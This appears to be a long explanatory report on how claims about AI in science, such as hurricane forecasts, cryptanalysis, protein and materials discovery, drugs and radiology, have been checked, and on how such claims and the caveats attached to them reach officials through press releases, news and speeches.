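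The center has used AI models since June 2025. AFP reported in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026) that Google DeepMind's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. The extra day matters to a city deciding whether to evacuate.

*The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, by the meteorologist Michael Lowry, compares DeepMind's model with the center's official forecasts for the 2026 season up to 6 September. The model predicted storms' paths better, by up to 30% at five days, and their strength about as well. A 30% improvement would cut a 200-mile error in a storm's position to 140 miles. Part of a season contains few storms, so one unusual storm can shift a five-day average a lot. But the model had also done very well in 2025, its first season.

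The center's forecasters can see the model's output before they publish, so by Lowry's figures they would have predicted paths better in 2026 by copying it. AI has taken over much of the work of predicting paths, but forecasters still make the final call, judge when a model has gone wrong, estimate flooding and write the warnings. When Hurricane Melissa approached Jamaica in October 2025, they used DeepMind's model, among others, to predict that the storm would strengthen very fast, which it did.

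DeepMind's claims have held up here. The company also had little to gain by exaggerating, because the next storm would have exposed it.

### A broken signature scheme

A digital signature proves that a message or software update comes from its apparent sender. Future quantum computers could forge many of the signatures in use today, so the US government's standards institute has been running a public contest for replacements. One candidate, HAWK, had been through two years of expert review without being broken when Anthropic published an attack on it on 28 July 2026. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, the company reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, found the attack in 60 hours using about $100,000 of computing.

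The attack effectively halves HAWK's key strength. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each extra bit doubles an attacker's work. Halving the strength of a scheme meant to have 128 bits cuts the work from 2^128 steps to 2^64, about 18 billion billion times fewer.

HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*. They could decide so fast because experts can follow an attack step by step. They also had more reason than anyone to find a mistake in the attack, so their concession is better evidence than praise from a scientist the company chose to quote.

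That article's headline is about a claim that is even easier to check. RSA-896 is a 270-digit number that people had been trying to split into its two prime factors, and anyone can confirm a proposed answer by multiplying the factors.

Nobody was using HAWK yet, so the attack exposed no one's messages, and one broken candidate doesn't show how often Claude would succeed against others. Human experts had missed the weakness in two years of review. But experts were needed to recognise that the attack was sound, which they did within a day, and the contest still needs people to design new candidates. By December the US National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause such work, according to The New York Times.

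### Proteins made to order

Many modern drugs work by attaching tightly to a target in the body. A small protein that does this is called a binder, and designing one from scratch has historically taken protein engineers months per target. To find out whether a new design works, a laboratory has to make the protein and test whether it sticks to the target.

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that Anthropic had two outside firms, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, independently make and test the proteins Claude designed, and that making and testing them still takes weeks. According to Anthropic, 10% to 15% of designs work in a typical project today. Adaptyv Bio concluded that the Claude models matched or exceeded human experts on many tasks, and it published the protein sequences and measurements. Adaptyv sells tests to people who design proteins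 with AI, so it benefits when such designs look promising, but other laboratories can repeat its experiments.

*GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, contained a similar claim. According to UA.News, about 11% of the designs bound their targets, within the range Anthropic called typical. The word "intrinsic" was an overstatement, because specialised biology models had helped to supply sequences and choose candidates. The result is still remarkable for general-purpose models, and both companies' evidence came from laboratory tests rather than the models' own estimates.

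A binder that sticks in a test tube is only a possible starting point for a medicine.

### Millions of predicted crystals

Batteries, solar panels and computer chips depend on inorganic crystals, and finding a useful new one can take months of experiments. On 29 November 2023, Merchant and Cubuk (2023) announced in *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning* that Google DeepMind's AI tool GNoME had found 2.2 million new crystals, including 380,000 stable ones that could be used in future technologies. The company compared this to about 800 years' worth of knowledge.

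GNoME "found" a crystal when a calculation predicted that it could exist. A crystal is stable if it has no tendency to break down into other compounds. GNoME estimated stability from the arrangement of the atoms, and researchers then checked its estimates with a standard quantum-mechanical calculation. Most of the crystals had never been made. DeepMind said laboratories had independently made 736 of the stable ones, about 0.2%.

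Making the rest would be impractical. A robot laboratory whose results appeared in *Nature* on the same day attempted 58 compounds in 17 days. At that rate, it would need about 300 years to attempt 380,000.

Two experienced chemists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, did something much cheaper and read through the list. Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, reported scant evidence of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. Many were trivial variations on known materials, such as a known crystal with one metal swapped for a similar one. More than 18,000 contained scarce radioactive elements, which rules out almost any practical use. "We found quite a lot of things that were ridiculous," Cheetham said, as quoted in Briefly's *AI is dreaming up millions of new materials. Are they any good?*

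The critics questioned how useful the results were, but they wrote that the method gave credible compositions overall and that the underlying approach was sound, according to 404 Media's *Google says it discovered millions of new materials with AI*. Cheetham told 404 Media that if he wanted a material for a particular purpose, he wouldn't comb through more than two million candidates. DeepMind stood by its paper and replied that scientists around the world had already made hundreds of the materials.

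Both sides could be right. GNoME may be a good filter for chemists who already know what they are looking for, even if its results are very poor evidence of 800 years of progress.

The dispute then moved to whether the crystals were new. *AI makes mistakes with duplicate structures that haunt crystallography databases* reports that two years after the original paper came out, when it had about 1,000 citations, critics were calling for its retraction because many of the supposedly new crystals were duplicates. Outsiders were still checking the list at that point and had covered only a small part of it.

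### The robot that made "novel" materials

The A-Lab is a robot laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, and its team worked with researchers from Google DeepMind. AI software chose the target materials and recipes, and a robot arm measured, mixed and heated the powders (Helix, 2026). The software also judged whether each attempt had worked. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, by Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, reported that the A-Lab had made 41 of its 58 target compounds (71%).

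The A-Lab's software used X-ray diffraction to identify its products. X-rays bounce off a powder at angles that depend on how its atoms are arranged, but some different arrangements produce nearly the same pattern. In an ordered compound, two metals may alternate like the black and white squares of a chessboard, while in a disordered one they are scattered at random in the same proportions. The A-Lab's targets were ordered compounds that nobody had made. If the robot had made a disordered version instead, the product might have been something chemists had known for decades.

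Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, concluded that this was the likely explanation for two thirds of the claimed successes, which would leave at most about 14 of the 41. Chemistry World summarised their conclusion as no new materials. The team, from Princeton and University College London, needed only published data and expertise, and posted a preprint on 8 January 2024, about six weeks after the original paper.

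The official correction took far longer. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2026) wrote that their claims of novelty had been "subject to misinterpretation", because they had meant that the materials were new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They removed one compound because it had been in the training data. They re-examined the other 40 patterns by hand, confirming 36 and calling four inconclusive. Independent reviewers assessed this work. The paper's title now refers to "inorganic materials" instead of "novel materials".

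Readers' misinterpretation in 2023 was understandable, since the paper's title included the word "novel". The two sides still disagree about the chemistry. If a disordered compound counts as a failure to make the ordered one, the counts of 36 and 14 successes can't both be right. The robot can still make compounds around the clock from recipes chosen by software, which is useful but attracted much less attention than the claim of 41 new materials.

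Chemists had clearly explained the problem of disorder by March 2024, but it came up again two years later. Microsoft had presented a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen as new and as the proof of concept for MatterGen, its AI system for designing materials. In *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, Juelsholt (2026) argued that the compound was in MatterGen's training data, and that such tools often mistake known disordered materials for new ordered ones.

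Human crystallographers therefore became more important to the A-Lab's results, because they found the errors and then checked the repairs. That could change. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes giving Claude Opus 5 a two-sentence prompt and the raw data from two kinds of test run by a contract laboratory. Claude finished the analyses in 23 and 19 minutes and put the sample's purity at 96.4%, against the laboratory's 96.33%. Anthropic chose both examples, and they used different techniques from the A-Lab's, so they are only weak evidence that software will soon judge its own products better than it did in 2023.

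### An enzyme with an unknown job

Bacteria use a system called CRISPR to recognise and cut the DNA of viruses. Biologists first noticed it as an odd series of repeats in bacterial DNA and later turned it into a tool for editing genes. Anthropic invoked that history on 23 September 2026 in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*.

The company's new biology group gave Claude one instruction, to find new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) reports that agents running Claude Mythos 5 then searched a database of 1.9 billion groups of similar proteins for 21.5 hours. They examined about 200,000 groups of reverse transcriptases, scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins and filed 19 reports for people to read. One agent, reading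 the raw DNA beside an unusual enzyme, noted that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye".

The agents found an enzyme, a partner gene and 3 to 21 copies of a repeat, all in viruses that infect bacteria. Anthropic named the system ART. Anthropic's scientists then showed in the laboratory that the repeats are copied into separate short RNAs. They have not shown that the enzyme is active.

*Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, was more open about its numbers than most AI announcements. It gave the size of the search and included an analysis of the agents' transcripts. Outsiders have disputed how new the finding was, how much Claude did alone and how much the finding matters.

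Anthropic acknowledged that earlier studies had identified the enzyme, but said that Claude appeared to be the first to notice the repeats and the partner gene. Manney's *An AI Went Looking Through DNA and Found Something Humans Had Missed* (2026) made a stronger claim in its title. But Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years and had known of the repeats for more than a year. His team had not published, so Anthropic could truthfully say that it knew of no earlier published description. Seth Shipman of the Gladstone Institutes told The New York Times that many people in the field knew about these systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026).

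A literature search is quick, but it can't find unpublished work. Anthropic could have asked the few laboratories that study these enzymes, which would have taken perhaps a week.

Mestre's team had also used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and shared unpublished results with it. He wondered whether Anthropic had used those conversations to train later models. The company said that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts and that its biology team could not read them. In *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026), Mestre called the result "essentially the same finding" as his team's, but he did not allege deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search to a greater extent than Anthropic suggested.

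The transcripts are reasonable evidence against his suspicion, since they record an agent noticing the pattern in the raw sequence. But they don't show what the model had learned in training. Tristan Buckmaster's questions about his Codex sessions were left open for the same reason. Mestre has stopped using Claude.

Anthropic's statements differ slightly on how autonomously Claude worked. According to its announcement, the scientists provided only the first prompt and did the laboratory work. The technical report describes a second phase in which the scientists directed the analysis while Claude wrote and ran the code, and chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that Claude had found the system "mostly, though not entirely". The search therefore looks autonomous, but the research that followed was a collaboration.

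The hardest thing to check is whether ART matters. Feng Zhang of MIT, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing, reviewed the report and called the finding "genuinely intriguing". Other biologists were annoyed. Newsroom America's *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026) describes a widely shared post, endorsed by the head of the drug company Eli Lilly, that said finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part and the real discovery is working out what it does.

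The history of CRISPR supports that view. Japanese researchers noticed the repeats in 1987. Biologists showed in 2007 that the repeats were part of an immune system, and in 2012 they adapted that system into a gene-cutting tool. Regulators approved the first medicine based on it in 2023. The 1987 discovery was essential, but nobody at the time could have known whether it would lead to anything, and most odd patterns in DNA lead nowhere. As of early October 2026, nobody knew what ART does. Finding out will take experiments, and human scientists still do all of the experiments at Anthropic.

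### Drugs designed by AI

Drug companies test a new drug on people in three phases. Phase 1 mainly tests safety, phase 2 looks for signs that the drug works, and phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. Together, the phases usually take more than five years and cost far more than designing the molecule.

In January 2020 the British company Exscientia and its Japanese partner Sumitomo Dainippon announced what they called the first AI-designed drug to enter human trials, a treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder. They said finding it had taken less than 12 months instead of the usual four and a half years. The companies dropped the drug after phase 1 because it had not met their criteria. The claim about speed may well have been true, but it covered only the cheap part of drug development.

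*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024), by Madura Jayatunga and colleagues, several of them at the Boston Consulting Group, is the best-known count of how such drugs have performed. Of 24 AI-discovered molecules that had finished phase 1, 21 had succeeded, or 87.5%, compared with a historical rate of 40% to 65%. In phase 2, four out of ten had succeeded, about the same rate as for other drugs.

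AI seems to help chemists design molecules that are safe and behave well in the body, at least at the companies that use it. There is no sign yet that it helps them choose the right biological target, and choosing the wrong one is the main reason drugs fail in phase 2. But four successes out of ten in phase 2 is consistent with a true success rate of anywhere from about 12% to 74%, so AI could have greatly improved the rate or made it worse.

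Results since then have been mixed. In 2025 the biotechnology company Recursion abandoned its drug for a disease of the brain's blood vessels after longer follow-up failed to confirm early signs of benefit. The same year, Insilico Medicine published a trial of rentosertib, an AI-designed drug for a fatal scarring of the lungs. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more than before, while those on placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. The trial had only 71 patients in four groups, so the difference could be partly due to chance.

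Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, is the most successful drug candidate that has been called AI-designed. Takeda reported in December 2025 that it had succeeded in phase 3 trials. Its inventors used software that combines physics calculations with machine learning, so whether it counts as AI-designed depends on how the term is defined.

If a drug takes 12 years from first idea to approval, and AI cuts the design stage from four and a half years to one, patients still wait eight and a half years. If AI also produces many more candidate drugs, trials will run short of doctors, nurses and volunteers.

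### Watson for Oncology

In 2011 IBM's Watson, a question-answering computer, beat two champions of the American quiz show Jeopardy!, and IBM then set out to sell Watson to hospitals. Doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York trained a version called Watson for Oncology, which read a patient's details and recommended treatments. IBM presented it as a way to bring the expertise of a leading cancer centre to hospitals around the world.

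Hospitals could easily check whether Watson agreed with their own doctors. At Manipal Hospitals in India, Watson's recommendations matched the doctors' in 93% of 638 breast cancer cases. At Gachon University Gil Medical Center in South Korea, they matched for 49% of 656 patients with colon cancer. The Korean figure didn't prove that Watson was wrong, because treatments, guidelines and insurance rules differ between countries. High agreement didn't prove that Watson was useful either, since a system that always agrees with the doctors adds nothing to their decisions, except perhaps speed or reassurance.

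Watson's value depended on whether patients did better when their doctors used it, and testing that would have taken a trial lasting years. The health news site STAT pointed out in 2017 that IBM had published no study of how Watson affected doctors or patients, although dozens of hospitals were already using it. In 2018 STAT obtained internal IBM documents that described "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations, and reported that doctors had trained Watson largely on invented cases instead of real patients' records. IBM sold much of its Watson health business in 2022.

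Hospitals lost money because the evidence was missing. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas spent $62 million on a separate Watson project, according to a university audit, and stopped it before doctors had used it to treat patients. Its oncologists kept their jobs, and no hospital seems to have planned to replace its oncologists with Watson. A modern language model reads medical records far better than Watson did, so the failure is weak evidence about what AI can do for cancer patients in 2026. It is more useful as an example of how long a medical claim can last when nobody tests it in a trial.

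### "Stop training radiologists"

Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of modern AI and later a Nobel laureate, told a conference in Toronto in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now". He said it was obvious that AI would read medical scans better than radiologists within five years, though it might take ten. He was advising governments and hospitals about experts, not promoting a product, so his prediction is the closest precedent for officials now considering how many mathematicians a country needs.

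Hospitals kept training radiologists. Deena Mousa wrote in Works in Progress in September 2025 that American programmes had offered a record 1,208 radiology training places that year, 4% more than in 2024. Radiologists' average income was $520,000, up 48% since 2015 and the second-highest of any medical specialty in the country. The New York Times reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic employed more than 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016.

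By then the US regulator had cleared more than 700 AI radiology products. One reason they had so little effect is that a product that scored well at one hospital often did worse at the next. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues trained an AI to spot pneumonia on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems. They found that it could also tell which system an image came from more than 99.9% of the time. Pneumonia appeared in 34% of the X-rays from one system and about 1% from the other, so the AI could score well by recognising the hospital system. Finding a problem like this requires testing the product at every new hospital.

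Radiologists also spend only 36% of their time reading scans, according to a study Mousa cites. The rest goes to work such as talking to patients and other doctors, supervising scans and teaching. When reading gets faster, hospitals tend to order more scans.

A proper check of AI in radiology is possible but slow. Between April 2021 and December 2022, Swedish researchers randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to ordinary breast screening, in which two radiologists read every image, or to screening in which AI determined whether one or two radiologists read each image. Screening with AI cut the reading work by 44% and detected 29% more cancers. The researchers then waited two years to count the cancers diagnosed between screenings, because those are often tumours that the first reading missed. There were 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The final results appeared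 in January 2026, almost five years after the trial began.

AI makes radiologists far more productive at one important task, and patients don't seem to be worse off. Hinton told The New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He may yet be right about the scans, but his forecast would have been harmful as advice about training. If American hospitals had stopped taking trainees in 2016, the last radiologists would have qualified in about 2021, and the country would now be short of roughly 5,000.

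### Truth in a day, importance in decades

Accuracy is nearly all that anyone wants from a hurricane forecast, so a check that shows it is right also shows that it is useful. Drug trials also test both, but the results take years. In mathematics and genetics, Lean can confirm a theorem and an outsider can confirm in hours that the ART repeats exist, but neither check shows whether the result will lead to anything.

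| Claim | Time to check whether it is true | Time to learn whether it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | One day | Unknown, because nobody can yet explain the proof |
| Attack on HAWK | One day | One day: the designers withdrew the scheme |
| DeepMind's hurricane forecasts | Days for one forecast, a season for a fair average | The same |
| Protein binders | Weeks | Years of drug development |
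| ART repeats | Hours for the pattern; its novelty is still in dispute | Unknown; for CRISPR, 20 years to learn its function |
| A-Lab's materials | Six weeks for a critique, more than two years for a correction | Unknown |
| GNoME's stable crystals | About 300 years at the A-Lab's pace | Longer |
| AI in breast screening | Almost five years | The same |

Companies mostly announce results once the check in the middle column is done or, with GNoME, once a calculation has been used in its place. Funders mostly pay for what is in the right-hand column. A biologist who spends four years trying to find out what an enzyme does before publishing looks slow beside 949 agent sessions in a day, because answering that question takes longer.

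Anthropic says in its post on protein design that most recent AI discoveries have come in areas where verification is relatively fast. Developers can also show off results soonest in those areas. An official who judges AI by the announcements therefore sees the fields where it does best, and will probably expect too much of it in medicine or materials.

Slow checks can also make AI look worse than it is. The drugs in Jayatunga's count had finished their trials by the end of 2023, so their designers used AI from several years earlier. A drug designed with a 2026 model will not have phase 3 results until the early 2030s.

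## How do company claims reach officials and funders, and what gets lost on the way?

Ministers and heads of funding agencies rarely read a company's technical paper, or even the blog post that announces it. A claim usually reaches them after several people have rewritten it: a press officer, a wire reporter, a newsletter writer, an adviser preparing a briefing, and a speechwriter. Each tends to have less space than the one before, leaving less room for qualifications. Much of the best evidence on where caveats get lost comes from medicine, because researchers have studied the early steps most closely in health news.

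### From the paper to the press release

Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *Association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, compared 462 press releases on health research that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, and 668 news stories about the same research, with the original papers. A release counted as exaggerated if, for example, it claimed that wine raises the risk of cancer when the paper reported only that wine drinkers had more cancer.

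| Kind of exaggeration | Releases that exaggerated | News that exaggerated when the release did | News that exaggerated when the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| More direct advice than the paper gave | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| A cause inferred from a mere correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Conclusions about people from animals or cells | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Most of the exaggeration was already in the press releases, which universities write and scientists normally approve, though journalists added some of their own. The true rates of exaggeration are probably higher, because the researchers assumed each paper was accurate and some papers exaggerate too.

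The universities' exaggerated press releases got only slightly more news coverage than the others. Of the releases with exaggerated advice, 59% got some coverage, compared with 52% of the rest. The gaps for the other two kinds of exaggeration were also about seven percentage points. All three gaps were small enough to be chance, but the sample was too small to rule out a real advantage of about 20 points.

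A journalist who doubts a university's press release can usually read the paper behind it, but AI companies don't always provide one. Anthropic's most widely quoted figures of June 2026, on how much of its code Claude wrote, came from an essay based on the company's internal data.

### An experiment with the wording

The 2014 study could not show that releases cause exaggerated news, because a topic that tempts a press officer to exaggerate may also tempt a reporter. Several of the same researchers therefore ran a randomised trial, reported in *Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019). Nine British press offices sent the researchers their releases just before issuing them. For each release, the researchers randomly suggested a more accurate main claim, a sentence explaining whether the study could show cause and effect, both, or only a harmless change of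 synonym. They examined 2,257 news stories arising from the 312 releases.

News headlines matched the evidence 56% of the time when the researchers had tried to correct the main claim, and 52% when they hadn't. This small improvement was statistically significant, but the one in the stories' main claims was not. One reason for these weak results is that the trial changed few releases. The researchers had meant to correct 144, but many were already accurate or made no causal claim, and the press offices accepted only 35 of the 59 corrections suggested. Many releases in the comparison group were also already accurate. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, found that causal overstatements in press releases had become less common after the 2014 study.

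The gap was much larger when the researchers sorted releases by what they actually contained. Headlines matched the evidence 60% of the time when the release did, and 32% when it didn't. This comparison is weaker evidence, because careful press offices may differ in other ways.

The trial also showed that newsrooms dropped most of the caveats that press releases included. When a release contained a sentence about what the study could prove, only 20% of the resulting news stories had one, and no story did when the release left it out. A reporter can delete a separate sentence without changing the story's main point, but must rewrite the claim itself to remove a "may" or "is linked to".

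The opening paragraph of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement didn't mention the outside force, which made that condition easy to lose. If the first sentence had described "a fluid driven by an outside force", a reporter would have had to remove the condition deliberately.

The nine press offices, which belonged to journals, universities and research funders, didn't lose coverage by using accurate wording. The news covered 55% of releases whether or not the researchers had tried to correct the claims. A company that is also writing for investors may still prefer bolder wording.

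### News about AI

Press releases probably affect which research officials hear about. According to *Regional disparities in US media coverage of archaeology research*, 70% of archaeology papers with a release on the American service EurekAlert! received US media coverage, compared with 22% of papers without one. Part of the gap must be because press offices promote the papers that journalists will like.

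Few press releases get much scrutiny from a range of journalists. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) analyses releases from thousands of companies on subjects from cosmetics to government. Of the 32,789 that received any coverage, 88% appeared in only one outlet, mostly because a wire service republished the text or a single editor picked it up. A claim about a famous theorem gets far more attention than that, but a claim that AI has improved a factory process may not.

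In 2018, nearly 60% of British news articles about AI were tied to an industry product, initiative or announcement, according to the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities.

Newer studies have more mixed findings. *Framing artificial intelligence in Chilean digital press*, based on 1,466 news items, describes a shift "from concern to optimism" after ChatGPT launched. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026), based on 12,924 articles from 12 sources, reports that North American news leans towards cautionary stories.

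A cautionary story can still pass on hype. If a journalist takes a company's forecast that AI will replace accountants next year and presents it as a warning, an official who reads the article gets the company's claim.

Scientific American and Quanta Magazine reported the disputes over credit and corrected or qualified several of the summer's claims, but an official had to read specialist journalism to learn this. The mathematician Michael Harris had earlier complained that mass media and some scientific publications repeat industry claims "uncritically" (Harris (2026), in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*), which was too sweeping for the months that followed.

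Headlines are riskier than articles. Adams and colleagues point out that headlines are usually written by sub-editors, who are one step further from the press release than the reporter. Many busy people see only the headline. Euronews, for example, ran one that credited the Riemann proof to AI alone.

### The study that MIT disowned

In the best-documented case of an unreliable claim about AI reaching officials, the claim came from Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), rather than from a company.

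Toner-Rodgers (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, described an experiment at a large, unnamed American company. The company had supposedly given 1,018 scientists an AI tool for inventing materials, team by team in random order, so he could compare those who had it with those still waiting. He reported that the tool led scientists to discover 44% more materials, file 39% more patents and build 17% more product prototypes with the new materials. He also reported that the best tenth of scientists became 81% more productive, the bottom third barely improved, and 82% of the scientists were less satisfied with their work.

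The paper seemed to answer officials' main question, which was whether AI speeds up real research. Its findings were also flattering to experts, since the gains went to people who could tell good suggestions from bad ones.

A witness cited the paper in testimony to Congress in November 2024, and Nature wrote about it a few weeks later. On 27 March 2025 the Congressional Research Service, the nonpartisan office that does research for members of Congress, included it in a briefing titled *Case Studies of How Generative Artificial Intelligence is Changing Work*. Five days later Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, relied on it in a speech in Frankfurt.

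The briefing gave the 44% as a finding and didn't mention that no journal had published the study. It also left out Toner-Rodgers's statement that, after costs, the tool made research only 13% to 15% more efficient. The briefing reported that the company had fired 3% of its scientists and replaced them. According to the paper, the company had hired more scientists than it fired, which would matter to a member of Congress wondering whether AI reduces the need for scientists.

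By then the study was already in doubt. On 5 January Charles Elkan, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, had emailed Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, the two MIT professors who had championed it. Dugan and Lahart's *An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study* reports that Elkan thought the tool sounded too good for the date the company had supposedly introduced it. He knew of only two American materials companies with that many scientists, 3M and Corning, and wondered why either would keep such valuable software secret.

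On 31 January Corning complained to the World Intellectual Property Organization, a United Nations agency, about the web address corningresearch.com. The agency found that Toner-Rodgers had apparently registered it. MIT began a confidential review in early February. On 16 May it announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and that Toner-Rodgers had left the university. He told classmates that he had used real data and had faked only the agreement giving him permission to use it. Corning and 3M told The Wall Street Journal that they had not run the experiment or shared data with him.

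The Congressional Research Service removed the study in an update dated 16 May, the day of MIT's announcement, and explained why, but the correction couldn't reach everyone who had read the first version. Lagarde had cited the paper and two other studies to support her point that AI may help the best workers most, and predicted more inequality in the labour market. Bloomberg reported that prediction in a story that American Banker published as *Lagarde sees danger that AI could breed inequality in Europe*, which reached people who were unlikely to check her footnotes.

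About twelve weeks passed between Elkan's email and the two official uses of the paper. Neither Lagarde nor the author of the briefing could have known about MIT's review, because it was confidential. They could have asked, as Elkan had, which company was involved, but by then the paper had the apparent approval of two famous economists, Nature and The Wall Street Journal. Officials may mistake approval from several sources for several independent checks, but these sources were all relying on the same unchecked data.

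Expertise in the subject didn't always help either. *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!*, a detailed critique of the paper in The BS Detector, admits that its writer saw the press coverage but didn't open the paper, because the results sounded reasonable. A false result that matches what people expect can spread further than a surprising one. By contrast, GNoME's 2.2 million crystals seemed odd enough to chemists that they read the list.

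### Into speeches and strategies

Speechwriters also drop conditions. In the same speech, Lagarde (2025), in *The transformative power of AI*, quoted Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's comparison of future AI to "a country of geniuses in a data centre". She added "If this proves to be correct", but in the next paragraph she urged Europe to act "with the mindset that this future will likely come to pass". Amodei had written in the 2024 essay she quoted that such AI could arrive as early as 2026 or take much longer.

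Lagarde had said earlier that she could not know which forecasts were right, and argued that Europe had lost a great deal by adopting the internet slowly, so she wasn't simply fooled. Acting as if a forecast is true can be a sensible precaution. Amodei's phrase also sounds less fanciful now that 10,000 AI agents have settled a Millennium problem in 88 hours. But a listener who remembered only the word "likely" believed something more definite than Amodei had written.

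The UK government's *AI for Science Strategy*, published in November 2025 to direct up to £137 million, kept more of its caveats. The strategy described AI able to automate scientific discovery as "several steps away" and still in need of real-world testing. But in the foreword, which readers see first, two ministers called the potential for new companies and rapid growth "both real and imminent".

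The version of the strategy sent to Parliament claims that AI is speeding up research in nearly every field. Among other sources, it cites a University of Cambridge item saying that AI had made drug design for Parkinson's disease ten times faster. The strategy adds that AI could "slash" the average drug discovery time, but years of clinical trials would still follow. It also cites "strong evidence" that robot laboratories would substantially accelerate science, although chemists had been disputing most of the successes of one such laboratory, the A-Lab, for nearly two years.

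### How officials weigh what reaches them

Officials might correct for all this if they treated weak evidence as weak. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, tested whether they do, mainly at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops where government officials meet researchers to plan evaluations of aid programmes. They asked officials, development-bank staff and researchers how large an effect they expected a programme to have and how sure they were, then showed them new results and asked again.

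Bayesian statistics provides a benchmark for how far a person should move:

new estimate = old estimate + k × (reported result − old estimate)

Here k is how far the official should move from the old estimate toward the new figure, as a fraction of the gap between them. It equals the variance of the old estimate, a measure of its uncertainty, divided by the sum of the two variances. Suppose an official expects an AI tool to raise output by 10%, and a company reports 30%. If the two figures are equally uncertain, k is one half and the official should expect 20%. If the company's figure comes from a small trial and has four times the variance of the official's estimate, k is one fifth and the official should expect 14%.

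Vivalt and Coville found that people reacted too little to this difference in uncertainty and changed their beliefs more in response to good news than to equally bad news. In their setting, these two biases could lead someone to expect an effect almost 10% larger than a Bayesian with the same starting beliefs would. The person would also be too confident, with a 95% range 31% narrower than it should be.

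Officials expected larger effects than researchers did and were more confident in their estimates, although they knew less about the programmes. But researchers were no less biased than officials when they saw new results. Vivalt and Coville suggest that the groups disagreed because they had previously seen different evidence. If that also holds for AI, improving the evidence officials receive will help more than teaching them statistics.

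The programmes had nothing to do with AI, and only 162 of the 526 eligible people at the workshops took part, because the researchers had to interview them during breaks. The workshops also attracted people who already cared about evidence, so other officials might do worse.

People responded better to uncertainty when they saw the number of people studied than when they saw an equivalent statistical range. In an AI announcement, the closest counterpart to that number is the number of attempts. A minister learns more from "ten problems solved out of 1,000 attempted" than from a paragraph about limitations, and the phrase is short enough to survive most rewriting.

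A large sample can also mislead. Nakajima (2021) asked American education officials to choose between studies and found that they preferred larger ones and those from places like their own, but did not prefer experiments to studies that only observed what happened. Toner-Rodgers's reported sample of 1,018 scientists would have appealed to them, but a sample size is easy to make up.

There is good evidence that officials act on research. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, worked with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. Mayors were willing to pay to learn the results of studies, valued larger studies more and changed their beliefs when they heard the findings. In a second experiment, the researchers told some mayors that reminder letters to taxpayers work, and those mayors' municipalities became 10 percentage points more likely to send them.

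One briefing is less likely to persuade a government to reorganise its universities than to send reminder letters, which are cheap and easy to copy. Hjort and colleagues gave the mayors accurate information through the national association of municipalities, which the mayors knew, but a mistaken claim from a trusted source might have worked as well.

### The certainty trough

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie described a similar pattern in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), which compared how much different groups doubted official statements about the accuracy of American nuclear missiles. The engineers who built and tested the guidance systems had many doubts, because they knew how much judgment went into the figures. People who opposed the missiles or favoured a rival weapon had even more. People in between, such as managers and officials, were the most certain. They relied on the missiles and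 trusted the organisations that made them, but had not done the technical work. MacKenzie called this the certainty trough, because their position is a dip on a graph of doubt against distance from the work.

A minister who has announced an AI programme is probably in that trough, and so is the head of a funding agency that has bought an AI tool. The company's engineers know how many runs failed and critics assume many did, while the officials see the demonstration and the success rate.

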